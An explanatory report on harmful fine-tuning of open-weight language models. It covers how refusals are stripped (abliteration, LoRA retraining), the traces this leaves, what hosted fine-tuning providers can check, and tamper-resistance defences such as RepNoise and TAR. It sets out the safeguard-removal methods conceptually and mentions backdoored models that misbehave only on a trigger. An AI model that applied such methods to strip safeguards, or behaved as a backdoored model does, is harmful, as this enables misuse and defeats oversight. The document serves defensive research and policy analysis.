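# Who can act on a harmful fine-tuning signature once model weights are public

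## What is a harmful fine-tuning signature, and who can still see it after release?

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. Developers of closed models keep this file on their own servers and let customers use the model only over the internet. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM, publish the weights for anyone to download, run and change. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and judged the technical methods for limiting their risks still immature.

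People usually adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on discharge letters to improve the letters it drafts. Harmful fine-tuning uses the same procedure to make a model comply with harmful requests or gain harmful skills. Both harmless and harmful fine-tuning produce a derivative, a model made by changing a released one.

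A harmful fine-tuning signature is a measurable trace that distinguishes harmful fine-tuning from benign fine-tuning. Researchers look for signatures because fine-tuning changes a model in systematic ways. Several exist, and some are strong. But someone has to be able to measure them, and once the weights are public, an attacker can train on private machines where nobody else monitors the run.

### How developers train refusal in, and how others take it out

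Chat models decline some requests because of refusal training, in which developers fine-tune them on harmful requests paired with refusals until they decline similar requests. The knowledge needed for a harmful answer mostly stays in the weights.

One way to undo a model's safety training is to train it again on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. This takes little data or money. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the counterterrorism centre at West Point, describes a case in which less than $200 of training on a single graphics card cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals to about one percent.

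Such runs need few computing resources because they use a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. The trainer freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change to W: ΔW = BA. If W is square with 4,096 rows, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536 at rank 8, a common setting.

The other way needs no training. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased this direction during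 a run, and refused harmless ones, including a request to list the benefits of yoga, when they added it. This held in 13 models of up to 72 billion parameters.

This refusal direction, written as r and scaled to length one, can also be used to edit the weights permanently. Replacing every matrix W that writes into the running activations with W − rrᵀW prevents the model from representing the direction. After this edit, Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of a standard set of harmful requests, up from 7.0%. Llama-2 7B complied with only 22.6% when given its default safety instructions, but 79.9% without them. Whoever runs the model can leave those instructions out.

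Hobbyists call this edit abliteration, and *INSEP* (2026) notes that open-source tools now automate it. Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that each has a distinct direction and that some refusal components survive when one direction is erased. Erasing a single direction still works well enough that people use the method widely. From here on, "stripped model" means any derivative whose maker deliberately removed its refusals, by whatever method.

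How much this matters depends on what the model can do once its refusals are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this on Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It multiplied the share of dangerous biology requests a model complies with by the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test that stands in for weapons-relevant knowledge. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the requests. Versions with their safeguards removed, some by fine-tuning on just 51 examples, complied with up to 95%. Removing safeguards barely changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. At 95% compliance, those accuracies would give products of 0.52 and 0.81, while most of the original models stayed below 0.05 at every size, so testing a model only with its safeguards intact misses most of the increase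 in danger as models get larger.

The measure is a proxy built from benign quiz questions, and the team tested only two model families, neither with defences designed to resist tampering. Stripping a model's safeguards can also damage it. Fine-tuned versions' answers to harmless questions scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse. Abliterated versions kept their quality on that test, but *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found that abliteration shifted models' calls on Warsaw share prices, a task that involves no refusals.

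### Where a signature can appear

The most obvious place to look for a signature is the training data. *Antibody* (2026) describes the typical harmful example as a harmful prompt followed by an answer that complies. Anyone who can read the training file can search for such pairs, but this misses data that looks innocent. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 carefully selected benign examples, many of them lists and maths questions, raised the success rate of attacks on a model to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones.

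A training example's gradient can reveal some of what its text does not show. The gradient is the set of small weight changes that would make the model more likely to produce that example's answer. Reddy and colleagues studied a known effect in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples with those of the model's own harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure sample matched those answers more closely than a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, where chance would give 50%. The signal was therefore weak in the Qwen model and good but far from certain in the Mistral model. An examiner needs both the training examples and the model to compute these figures.

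Examining a model's activations requires only a copy of the finished model and the hardware to run it. The examiner feeds in harmful and harmless prompts and checks whether the model still represents them differently. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026), the gap between the two groups fell to roughly zero after standard abliteration. Other ways of removing refusals may not leave this trace. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examined DarkIdol, a version of Llama 3.1 8B uncensored by fine-tuning, and found its refusal direction intact, so an examiner looking only for a missing direction would not detect the change.

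The last place a signature can appear is in the layer-by-layer difference between the original model's weights and the derivative's. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that the main directions of this difference encode the behaviours a model learned in fine-tuning. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 760 copies of four models on mixtures ranging from entirely benign to entirely harmful. They then scored each copy by how closely its weight change resembled known harmful and harmless ones. The scores ranked the copies almost perfectly by the share of harmful training data, with rank correlations between 0.986 and 0.992.

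Bao and colleagues' most useful control kept the harmful prompts but replaced the compliant answers with refusals. Scores stayed much lower, so the trace reflects what the training taught the model to do, not merely the subjects in the training data. The ordering held for both adapters and full fine-tuning. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

An examiner can compute this score without running the model or seeing any training data, but needs an attested reference, meaning original weights whose identity the publisher guarantees. The examiner would learn very little from subtracting the wrong original weights.

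Of these traces, the training data and gradients stay where the training took place. Activations and weight differences can be recovered from the finished model file, so outsiders can examine them only if they have that file.

### What the developer gives up at release

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual threat model for open weights. The defender acts once, before publication. The attacker then has the full weights and controls the data, the training objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), its schedule and the number of updates. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent, since a broken model is of little use.

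The attacker also chooses whether to share the result, which matters a great deal for detection because others can inspect a stripped model's weights only if the attacker uploads it. Either way, the developer cannot take back the original model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight release irreversible because users can copy, modify and redistribute a model beyond its developer's visibility or influence.

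A developer can ship a detector with the model, but an attacker can remove or avoid it. Suppose the official fine-tuning code computes a harmfulness score for each batch of examples and halts when the score is too high. The attacker can delete that check or train with other software, since the weights are only numbers and will load into any compatible program. Abliteration also avoids the check, because it involves no training loop in which the check could run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that users of open-weight models can trivially disable any safety tool that sits outside the model. A shipped detector can still help an honest company avoid damaging its own model by accident.

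Blocking harmful examples during training has the same problem. In *Gradient Immunity* (2026), the safeguard can survive harmful retraining if it blocks every harmful sample, but it fails once some get through and contribute gradients. On private hardware, the attacker chooses the samples and can try as many as they like. Developers can also try to build resistance into the weights themselves, but Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so these defences can at best make the attacker's work laborious.

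### Who is left to look

Several parties still handle models or training runs at some point. The table sets out what each can observe and do.

| Actor | What it sees | What it can do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original weights, its own training data, and any trial attacks it runs | Test a stripped copy, harden the model, delay or cancel publication | Before release |
| Hosted fine-tuning provider | The customer's data or instructions, the gradients, the activations and the resulting weights | Reject data, stop a run, withhold the result, close the account | Before, during and after each run on its servers |
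| Model hub | Uploaded weights, descriptions, tags and the claimed original; activations if it pays to run the model | Label, restrict, refuse or remove an upload | From upload onwards |
| Redistributor or registry | The weights it repackages, or the records of origin it keeps | Decline to copy or list a model, pass on its origin and any warning | As copies spread |
| Inference host (a company that runs models for customers) | The weights it loads, plus customers' prompts and the answers | Decline to load a model, filter, log, cut off a customer | Before loading and during use |
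| Public authority | Public uploads, whatever companies disclose, evidence from investigations | Test models, impose duties, investigate and penalise | Before release if it has access; otherwise after an upload or a harm |
| Person who fine-tunes and uses a model privately | Everything | Anything the hardware allows | At any time, with none of the others watching |

The hosted fine-tuning provider is by far the best placed to detect a signature, since it can measure all four kinds of trace and still stop the run. But an attacker who can download the weights has little reason to use a hosted service.

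The developer's opportunity to act comes before release, and most developers seem not to use it. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

Model hubs such as Hugging Face receive only what people choose to upload. Redistributors, further along the chain, compress or repackage other people's models. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model has been modified many times, often across several jurisdictions, it is hard to establish who is accountable for a harm.

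A company that hosts a model can control its use in ways that aren't possible once someone has downloaded the weights. *INSEP* lists input filters, rate limits, monitoring and access that the host can revoke. These help only if the host wants to use them. But the start-up Abliteration AI makes money from models with their refusals removed, according to heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026), which also notes that such models are useful to security teams. The company's latest product is a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The company advertises the removal, so nobody needs a detector to discover it.

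Public authorities can sometimes test a model before its weights are released. CTC Sentinel describes a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluation used the version that Moonshot ran on its own machines. Moonshot began serving the model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. Nobody outside the company could say how the model would behave once somebody removed its safeguards. 商傳媒 reports that the United States adopted a voluntary framework for pre-release safety checks in August, but that the framework does not cover open models.

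Adam Hadley, who wrote the CTC Sentinel article and directs Tech Against Terrorism, points out that a private user who runs a stripped model on their own hardware needs no account, is not logged, and depends on no provider that could withdraw access. In his organisation's tests, two stripped models downloaded from public sites complied with 89% and 100% of terrorism-related requests. A person who downloads one of these models does not need to fine-tune it, so they leave no signature of their own.

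### Detection, prevention and deterrence

Detection means establishing that harmful fine-tuning, or some other removal of safeguards, has happened. Prevention means making the act fail or making it impossible, whatever the actor is willing to risk. Deterrence means discouraging the act by making its expected penalty outweigh its benefit, which requires that somebody can find the actor and impose the penalty. A good detector may contribute to prevention or deterrence, but only if someone acts on its output.

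Hugging Face shows that detection alone can lead to little action. In July 2026, the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged with terms such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Because the uploaders had publicly identified these models themselves, even a flawless scanner would have given the site no new information. Many were still there in November. Stokel-Walker reports one removal, in early October, of a GLM-5.3 derivative whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. The same account continued to offer another abliterated GLM-5.3.

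The obstacle was policy. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it is unclear whether a model without refusals counts as one. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". His objection has some force, because security researchers have legitimate uses for such models. But even if a site rejected the objection and deleted all 6,500 models, every downloaded copy would still work, and the tools to make more from the originals would still be available.

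## What can a provider do when the fine-tuning runs on its own servers?

Some companies fine-tune models for customers on their own servers. The customer supplies examples, and the provider runs the training and makes the fine-tuned model available. According to *Antibody*, the main attractions are that the customer needs neither machine learning expertise nor much computing power, and can customise proprietary models whose weights are not public. Because the provider runs the training, it can see everything that an attacker on private hardware would keep hidden.

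### Where the provider can look and act

The provider can first decide whom to serve, because a fine-tuning job requires an account. It may set stricter requirements for its more capable models. For example, Microsoft (2026) gates access to GPT-5 reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains the model by scoring its answers.

The customer then uploads a training file, usually a list of prompts paired with the answers the customer wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* and Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* both require at least ten examples. Ten can be enough to compromise a model's safety training, even though Microsoft advises that ten are too few to change its answers noticeably.

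Microsoft screens a customer's training file for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content before training starts, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If any of the content exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. This stops openly harmful files before the provider uses any computing time to train on them, but harmful training data can look harmless when a reviewer considers each example separately.

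Training takes minutes to hours. For each batch of examples, the provider's software computes the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the desired answers, and the gradients used to change the weights. Microsoft lets customers follow the loss and pause a job that is not learning well. But the loss curve is a poor way to detect harm. In *Antibody*'s experiments, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the loss on both harmful and benign examples. To detect harm, a provider would have to compare individual examples or their gradients, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft lists such a comparison among its published checks.

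OpenAI and Microsoft both test the finished model. OpenAI assesses it in 13 categories, including illicit advice, violence and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and withholds it if too much of the output is harmful. Checkpoints, the copies saved during training, need the same testing because each one is a working model. When a customer pauses a job, Microsoft releases the checkpoint only after safety evaluations.

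The provider can still act after it has approved a model, as long as the model stays on its servers. Microsoft offers a content filter that screens prompts and answers in real time. A provider can also close the account. Thinking Machines Lab is a start-up whose Tinker service fine-tunes open-weight models. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to suspend a customer immediately for breaking its acceptable-use policy.

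Hosted fine-tuning is the only setting where a signature can stop the harm before anyone uses the model, because the provider has the fine-tuned model before the customer does. When a model hub scans an upload, the model's maker already has a working copy. Customers of a hosted service also cannot delete the detector or read its code, though they can learn something from its verdicts. A list of failed categories helps an honest customer clean up a file, but it also gives a dishonest one a hint about what to change.

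### How well an auditing agent detects harmful jobs

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a more thorough check, in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, investigates a finished fine-tuning job before the provider deploys the result. This auditor had access to the training file and to the model before and after fine-tuning.

It worked in turns and chose freely among six tools. It could:

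- read single examples from the training file;
- request a summary of the whole file, which other instances of a model compiled piece by piece;
- put questions to both models and compare their answers;
- write and run Python code;
- run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful prompts;
- run the same benchmark with the prompts adapted to the attack it suspected.

The adapted benchmark mattered because several of the altered models behaved well under ordinary testing and gave harmful answers only when prompted in the way the attacker had planned. The auditor could often infer these prompts from the training file and then try them on the model, which required access to both.

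Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10 and a written justification. The researchers counted every job that scored at or above a threshold they chose as an attack. Moving the threshold changes the false-positive rate, the share of benign jobs that the auditor flags.

The team tested 13 derivatives of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all made through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Eight came from attacks in the research literature. These included backdoors, which leave a model well behaved until a chosen trigger appears, and emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code leads to malicious behaviour on other subjects. All eight got past basic content moderation of the training data. The other five were benign, trained on general instructions, examples of helpful answers, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.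 The team included difficult benign cases because harmless training can also weaken a model's refusals.

For each set of tools, the auditor examined every job 20 times, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs. With all the tools and a threshold of 9, it detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows the share of attacks detected with some of the tool sets that Egler and colleagues compared.

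| Tools available to the auditor | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Of the tools the auditor used alone, reading the training data was the most useful at each of these false-positive rates. Questioning the models without seeing the data found almost nothing. The full set of tools did best at a 1% false-positive rate, with 56.2% detection, but detection fell to 6.2% when the researchers allowed no false alarms. The test included only 100 benign audits, so a single audit accounts for that difference. A provider whose customers submit far more varied jobs could see a quite different false-positive rate.

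Combining several audits made the results more consistent. A second-level auditor reviewed ten separate audits, could investigate further, and gave its own score. With only the training data and the two models to query, this arrangement detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives. A single auditor with the same tools detected 5.6%.

The team chose attacks that simpler checks miss, which makes the headline rate more impressive. A provider would use the auditor after a data screen had removed the obvious cases. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and its investigations lasted only about 20 turns, so the same design might do better with current models. Egler and colleagues also expect tools that read a model's internal activations to help, and a provider has the access these tools require.

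But the auditor is not yet reliable enough to decide cases by itself. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, ten of which are attacks. At the reported rates, the auditor would flag about six of the attacks and about 100 benign jobs, so roughly 95% of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. Someone would have to review these cases before the provider closed any accounts. This review would be difficult because some false alarms have a real basis. The Kashmiri model, for instance, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were neither very helpful nor coherent. The researchers also acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can prompt a benign model into misbehaving.

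### Changing how the model learns

Because the provider runs the training, it can accept a job and still limit what the model learns from suspicious examples. *Antibody* proposes a two-stage defence of this kind. The first stage hardens the model before any customer uses it, and the second reweights the customer's examples during training.

For each example in a batch, with prompt x and desired answer y, the provider computes a score:

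r = log( π(y | x) / π(refusal | x) )

Here π is the probability that the current model assigns to a piece of text, and the refusal is a stock sentence declining the request. If the prompt is harmful, a model with sound safety training should find the refusal more likely than the harmful answer, which gives a low score. If the prompt is a maths problem, the model should find the solution far more likely than a refusal, which gives a high score. The provider then converts the scores into weights that add up to one across the batch:

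wᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. For example, suppose a batch has two benign examples that each score 2 and one harmful example that scores −3. With τ = 1, the benign examples receive weights of about 0.498 each and the harmful one about 0.003. Each example's gradient is scaled by its weight, so the harmful example has almost no effect on the model.

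In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest school maths problems. They then gave the model 699 malicious prompts and used a moderation model to flag harmful responses. After ordinary training, the moderation model flagged 23.94% of responses. Hardening the model first reduced this to 13.02%, and adding the reweighting reduced it to 4.44%. A further change to the hardening stage, which trained the model to keep favouring refusals even after some harmful training, reduced it to 1.24%. Accuracy on maths problems, the customer's legitimate task, rose from 10.90% with ordinary training to 15.07% with the full defence.

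The defence was weaker on a dataset of general instructions, where the moderation model still flagged 24.18% of responses, compared with 39.48% after ordinary training. Because the example weights in a batch always add up to one, a batch that contains only harmful examples can still change the model. The harmful share in the experiments never exceeded a quarter. The score also depends on the model recognising what it should refuse, so the method offers little protection against harmful examples that the model doesn't recognise.

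Reweighting works only while the provider controls the training program, since anyone training the model privately can leave reweighting out. They can also skip methods that repair a model after training, such as Safe LoRA, which *Antibody* describes as projecting the trained adapter into a safe subspace.

### Who offers hosted fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to start jobs on May 7, 2026. On July 2, so did those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. As of early December 2026, the service that OpenAI's 13-category test applies to will therefore accept new training jobs for about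 another month.

In May 2026, Microsoft still offered fine-tuning for several closed OpenAI models on its Foundry platform, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. It also offered fine-tuning for four open-weight models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. The software company Tessl (2026) reports that businesses can also still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

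Thinking Machines Lab built Tinker around open-weight models. InfoQ (2025) reported that Tinker supported models as large as Qwen-235B-A22B. In July 2026 the company released its own model, Inkling. Customers could fine-tune it on Tinker, and anyone could download the full weights from Hugging Face (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Inkling is released under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling Model Card*, 2026).

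The companies publish much more specific checks for closed models than for open-weight ones. Microsoft describes its data screening and model tests for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, but not for the open-weight models on Foundry. Thinking Machines Lab's terms give it "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use through automated or manual review. The terms do not commit the company to any particular test, although Schulman, who helped develop the auditing agent, listed it as his employer in the study.

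Tinker's design also makes the provider's job harder. The customer writes a Python program that calls separate functions for training on data and for generating text from the model, instead of uploading a file and waiting. The customer can therefore send the data a little at a time, and may be able to question the model before training has finished. To stop harm, the provider has to check the data as it arrives and test the model repeatedly, because it may never be able to inspect a complete job at once.

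### What a refusal is worth

Refusing a customer can prevent the fine-tuning of a closed model, but only if every host refuses, leaving the customer no legitimate route to the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft both used to fine-tune GPT-4o, so a customer refused by one could try the other. Microsoft told customers that from April 2026 it would be the only provider for that model, which means fewer places to try. The customer may still pursue the same goal with an open-weight model, though perhaps a less capable one.

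Because Inkling's weights are public, someone whom Thinking Machines Lab suspends from Tinker can download the model from Hugging Face and fine-tune it on rented or private machines. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids removing the model's safeguards to do anything else the policy prohibits. The policy applies wherever someone uses the weights, but the company can't observe a private run.

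A provider can lose control of a model even when the fine-tuning job passes every check. Tinker's terms allow customers to download the open-weight models they have fine-tuned. Customers can then train the model further without supervision, and closing their account will not affect their copy.

Moving to private hardware takes some extra work. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* notes that training across several graphics processors often requires time to allocate resources and debug difficult software. This could hold back an unskilled attacker who wants to change a very large model. It matters far less for a model small enough to train on a single graphics processor, and not at all for abliteration, which involves no training. An attacker whose job is refused may not lose any money either, since Microsoft does not charge for jobs that fail its safety checks.

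A provider can also delay an attacker by ending their access. Thinking Machines Lab normally gives customers 30 days to retrieve stored data and weights after it ends their access, but not if it expels them for breaking the rules. An expelled attacker who has not already downloaded the derivative may have to start again. The delay prevents the harm only if the attacker gives up or someone uses the extra time to intervene.

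A record of the attempt may last longer. The provider knows which account submitted the job, how the customer paid, and what the job contained. But companies have good privacy reasons to keep little of this information. Microsoft does not store training data in connection with its safety evaluations, and keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. An investigator who later found a harmful derivative would learn from that verdict that a job had failed, but not what the customer had tried to teach the model. If the customer trained a model privately after the refusal, the record would not connect them to that derivative either. A refusal would deter only customers who expect someone to follow it up.

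Refusing a job works better when the customer meant no harm. Both *Antibody* and Egler and colleagues recognise that people can weaken a model's safety training by accident. Such a customer can correct the data and resubmit the job, and has no reason to take the same file to private hardware, even if the model's weights are public.

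## How can a model be trained to resist harmful fine-tuning or break under it?

Nobody can supervise a private training run, but every attacker has to start from the weights the developer chose to release. Researchers have therefore looked for weights from which harmful fine-tuning either makes little progress or ruins the model. If this worked, the defense would be built into the weights, and nobody would need to monitor the run.

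The developer can use the signature of harmful training only before releasing the weights. They collect harmful examples, measure the activations or gradients these produce, and change the model so that training on similar examples works poorly or damages it. Most of these methods do not recognise an attack after release, because weights contain no program that could examine a batch of examples. The developer can only shape the gradients that harmful data will produce and how following those gradients affects the rest of the model.

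*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) uses four conditions to judge a defence against harmful fine-tuning. An attacker should need more training steps than their budget allows. The model should keep its ordinary abilities, and honest users should still be able to fine-tune it for harmless tasks. The protection should extend to harmful examples that the developer did not use to build it.

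### Two strategies and a common starting point

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can try to prevent either property. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen published defences by which property they target. Twelve rely mainly on anchoring, which tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three rely on self-destruction, which lets harmful training proceed but tries to make the model's general ability collapse as it does.

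The idea goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), whose *Self-Destructing Models* looked for weights that people could still fine-tune for benign tasks but not easily for harmful ones. The paper used BERT-style models, an older type that fills in missing words instead of writing continuous text. Zloczower and colleagues class its method as anchoring, despite the paper's title, because it aims to keep the model bad at the harmful task, not to damage its general ability.

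Zloczower and colleagues also found that the fifteen defences reduce to four formulas, which they call loss templates. Each template gives a loss that the developer minimises before release. In the formulas below, θ is all the model's weights. The harmful loss, L_harm(θ), measures how poorly the model predicts answers that comply with harmful requests, and the capability loss, L_cap(θ), measures how poorly it does on general tasks. An attacker wants to lower L_harm without raising L_cap.

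All four templates build on an ordinary alignment loss:

L_align(θ) = L_safe(θ) + L_cap(θ)

L_safe measures how poorly the model predicts refusals to harmful requests. Minimising L_align alone produces a useful model that refuses these requests, but it does not protect the refusals from later training.

### Training refusals to survive small changes

One template prepares the model for a limited disturbance:

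L₁(θ) = max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_cap(θ)

Here δ is a change to the model, Δ is the set of changes the developer prepares for, and λ controls how much extra emphasis general ability receives. The developer searches Δ for the change that does the most damage, then adjusts θ to keep the alignment loss low despite it. Depending on the method, δ may alter the model's weights or its activations.

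Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, alter the activations. They had noticed that fine-tuning a model on partly harmful data shifted its activations on safety examples, and that the shift grew with the share of harmful data. Their method therefore creates similar shifts during safety training. For each batch of harmful prompts paired with refusals, the training program does the following:

1. It runs the model once and computes how the loss would respond to a change in each layer's activations.
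2. It works out the shift in activations that would raise the loss fastest, keeping the combined length of the shifts at a chosen limit, ρ.
3. It runs the model again with the shifts in place and updates the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

The shift for layer l is ρgₗ / ‖g‖, where gₗ is the gradient for that layer's activations and ‖g‖ is the combined length of the gradients for all layers. For example, if the combined length is 5 and one layer's gradient has length 3, that layer's shift has length 0.6ρ. Training therefore applies the largest shifts to the layers where a disturbance would do the most damage.

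Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for hosted fine-tuning, where a customer mixes some harmful examples into a mostly benign file. In their own tests, it lowered the harmfulness score by up to 9.8% compared with ordinary safety training, and performance on the customer's task fell by up to 1.8%. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train on harmful examples alone until the activations have moved much further than ρ, the size of the shift Vaccine trains the model to withstand.

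*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) disturbs only selected layers, because storing the shifts and gradients for every layer takes a lot of memory. Two methods that Zloczower and colleagues include, VAA and SAM-unlearning, disturb the weights instead. Another method, LoX, needs no additional training. It pushes the weights further along the main directions in which safety training moved them.

### Removing what the attacker wants to recover

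Practising against disturbances leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath, which would explain why attackers can recover them so quickly. A developer could instead try to remove the information itself:

L₂(θ) = L_align(θ) − β L_harm(θ) + α R(θ)

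The minus sign means the developer trains the model to become worse at predicting harmful answers. R measures how much useful structure remains in the activations that harmful text produces, while β and α set the strength of the two terms. Filtering dangerous text out of the original training data has a similar aim, but the developer must do it much earlier.

RepNoise, proposed by Rosati and colleagues, follows this template. The developer trains the model on harmless examples to keep it useful, and on harmful examples to raise its prediction loss and push the activations in each layer towards random noise. A statistic measures how far the activations are from noise by comparing a sample of them with a sample of random numbers. It approaches zero as the two distributions become alike.

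The noise matters because a model can get worse at writing harmful answers while its earlier layers still represent everything needed to write them, which leaves an attacker little to repair. Rosati and colleagues' tests on Llama-2 7B support this explanation. In one of their strongest attacks, they trained each model on 10,000 harmful examples and scored its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.73. A model defended without the noise term scored 0.77, so that defence did not help. With the noise term, the score was 0.12, compared with 0.05 before the attack.

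They claim this protection only for harmful examples drawn from the same distribution as those the developer used. Removing harmful information from the model increases how much an attacker must teach it, but doesn't prevent it from learning such information from the attacker's training data.

### Rehearsing the attack before release

A developer can also attack its own model during training and prepare it for the result:

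L₃(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

SimAttack is a simulated attack that produces the weights θ′. R penalises anything the developer does not want to find in θ′, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The penalty applies to the attacked model, but the developer can reduce it only by changing the original weights, θ.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built a method of this kind, called TAR. They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard that suppressed its knowledge of a dangerous subject. They then ran 750 rounds of further training, each of which worked roughly like this:

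1. Fine-tune temporary copies of the model for up to 64 steps each, using different simulated attacks.
2. Measure how well the safeguard survived in each copy, and compute the gradient that would improve it.
3. Compute another gradient that keeps the original model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.
4. Use both gradients to update the original model, and discard the copies.

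Calculating the gradient exactly would require tracing how each change to the starting weights affects the outcome of the whole simulated attack, which would take a huge amount of computation for a large model. Tamirisa and colleagues instead approximate it by applying the gradient computed for the attacked copy directly to the original.

The choice of penalty made a large difference. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps but soon fell again. They had more success rewarding high entropy, where the attacked model spreads its predictions widely over the possible next words. With this penalty, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in the run.

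The next table shows the results of the team's own tests on Llama-3 8B, which used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%. The scores after attack are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. Most attacks lasted 500 steps.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
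|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On average, the attacks recovered little of the suppressed knowledge, even though most ran for far longer than the 64 steps in the rehearsals. But TAR also lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss that many developers would not accept. It protected less consistently against some unfamiliar learning rates and against low-compute methods that train few parameters, such as LoRA.

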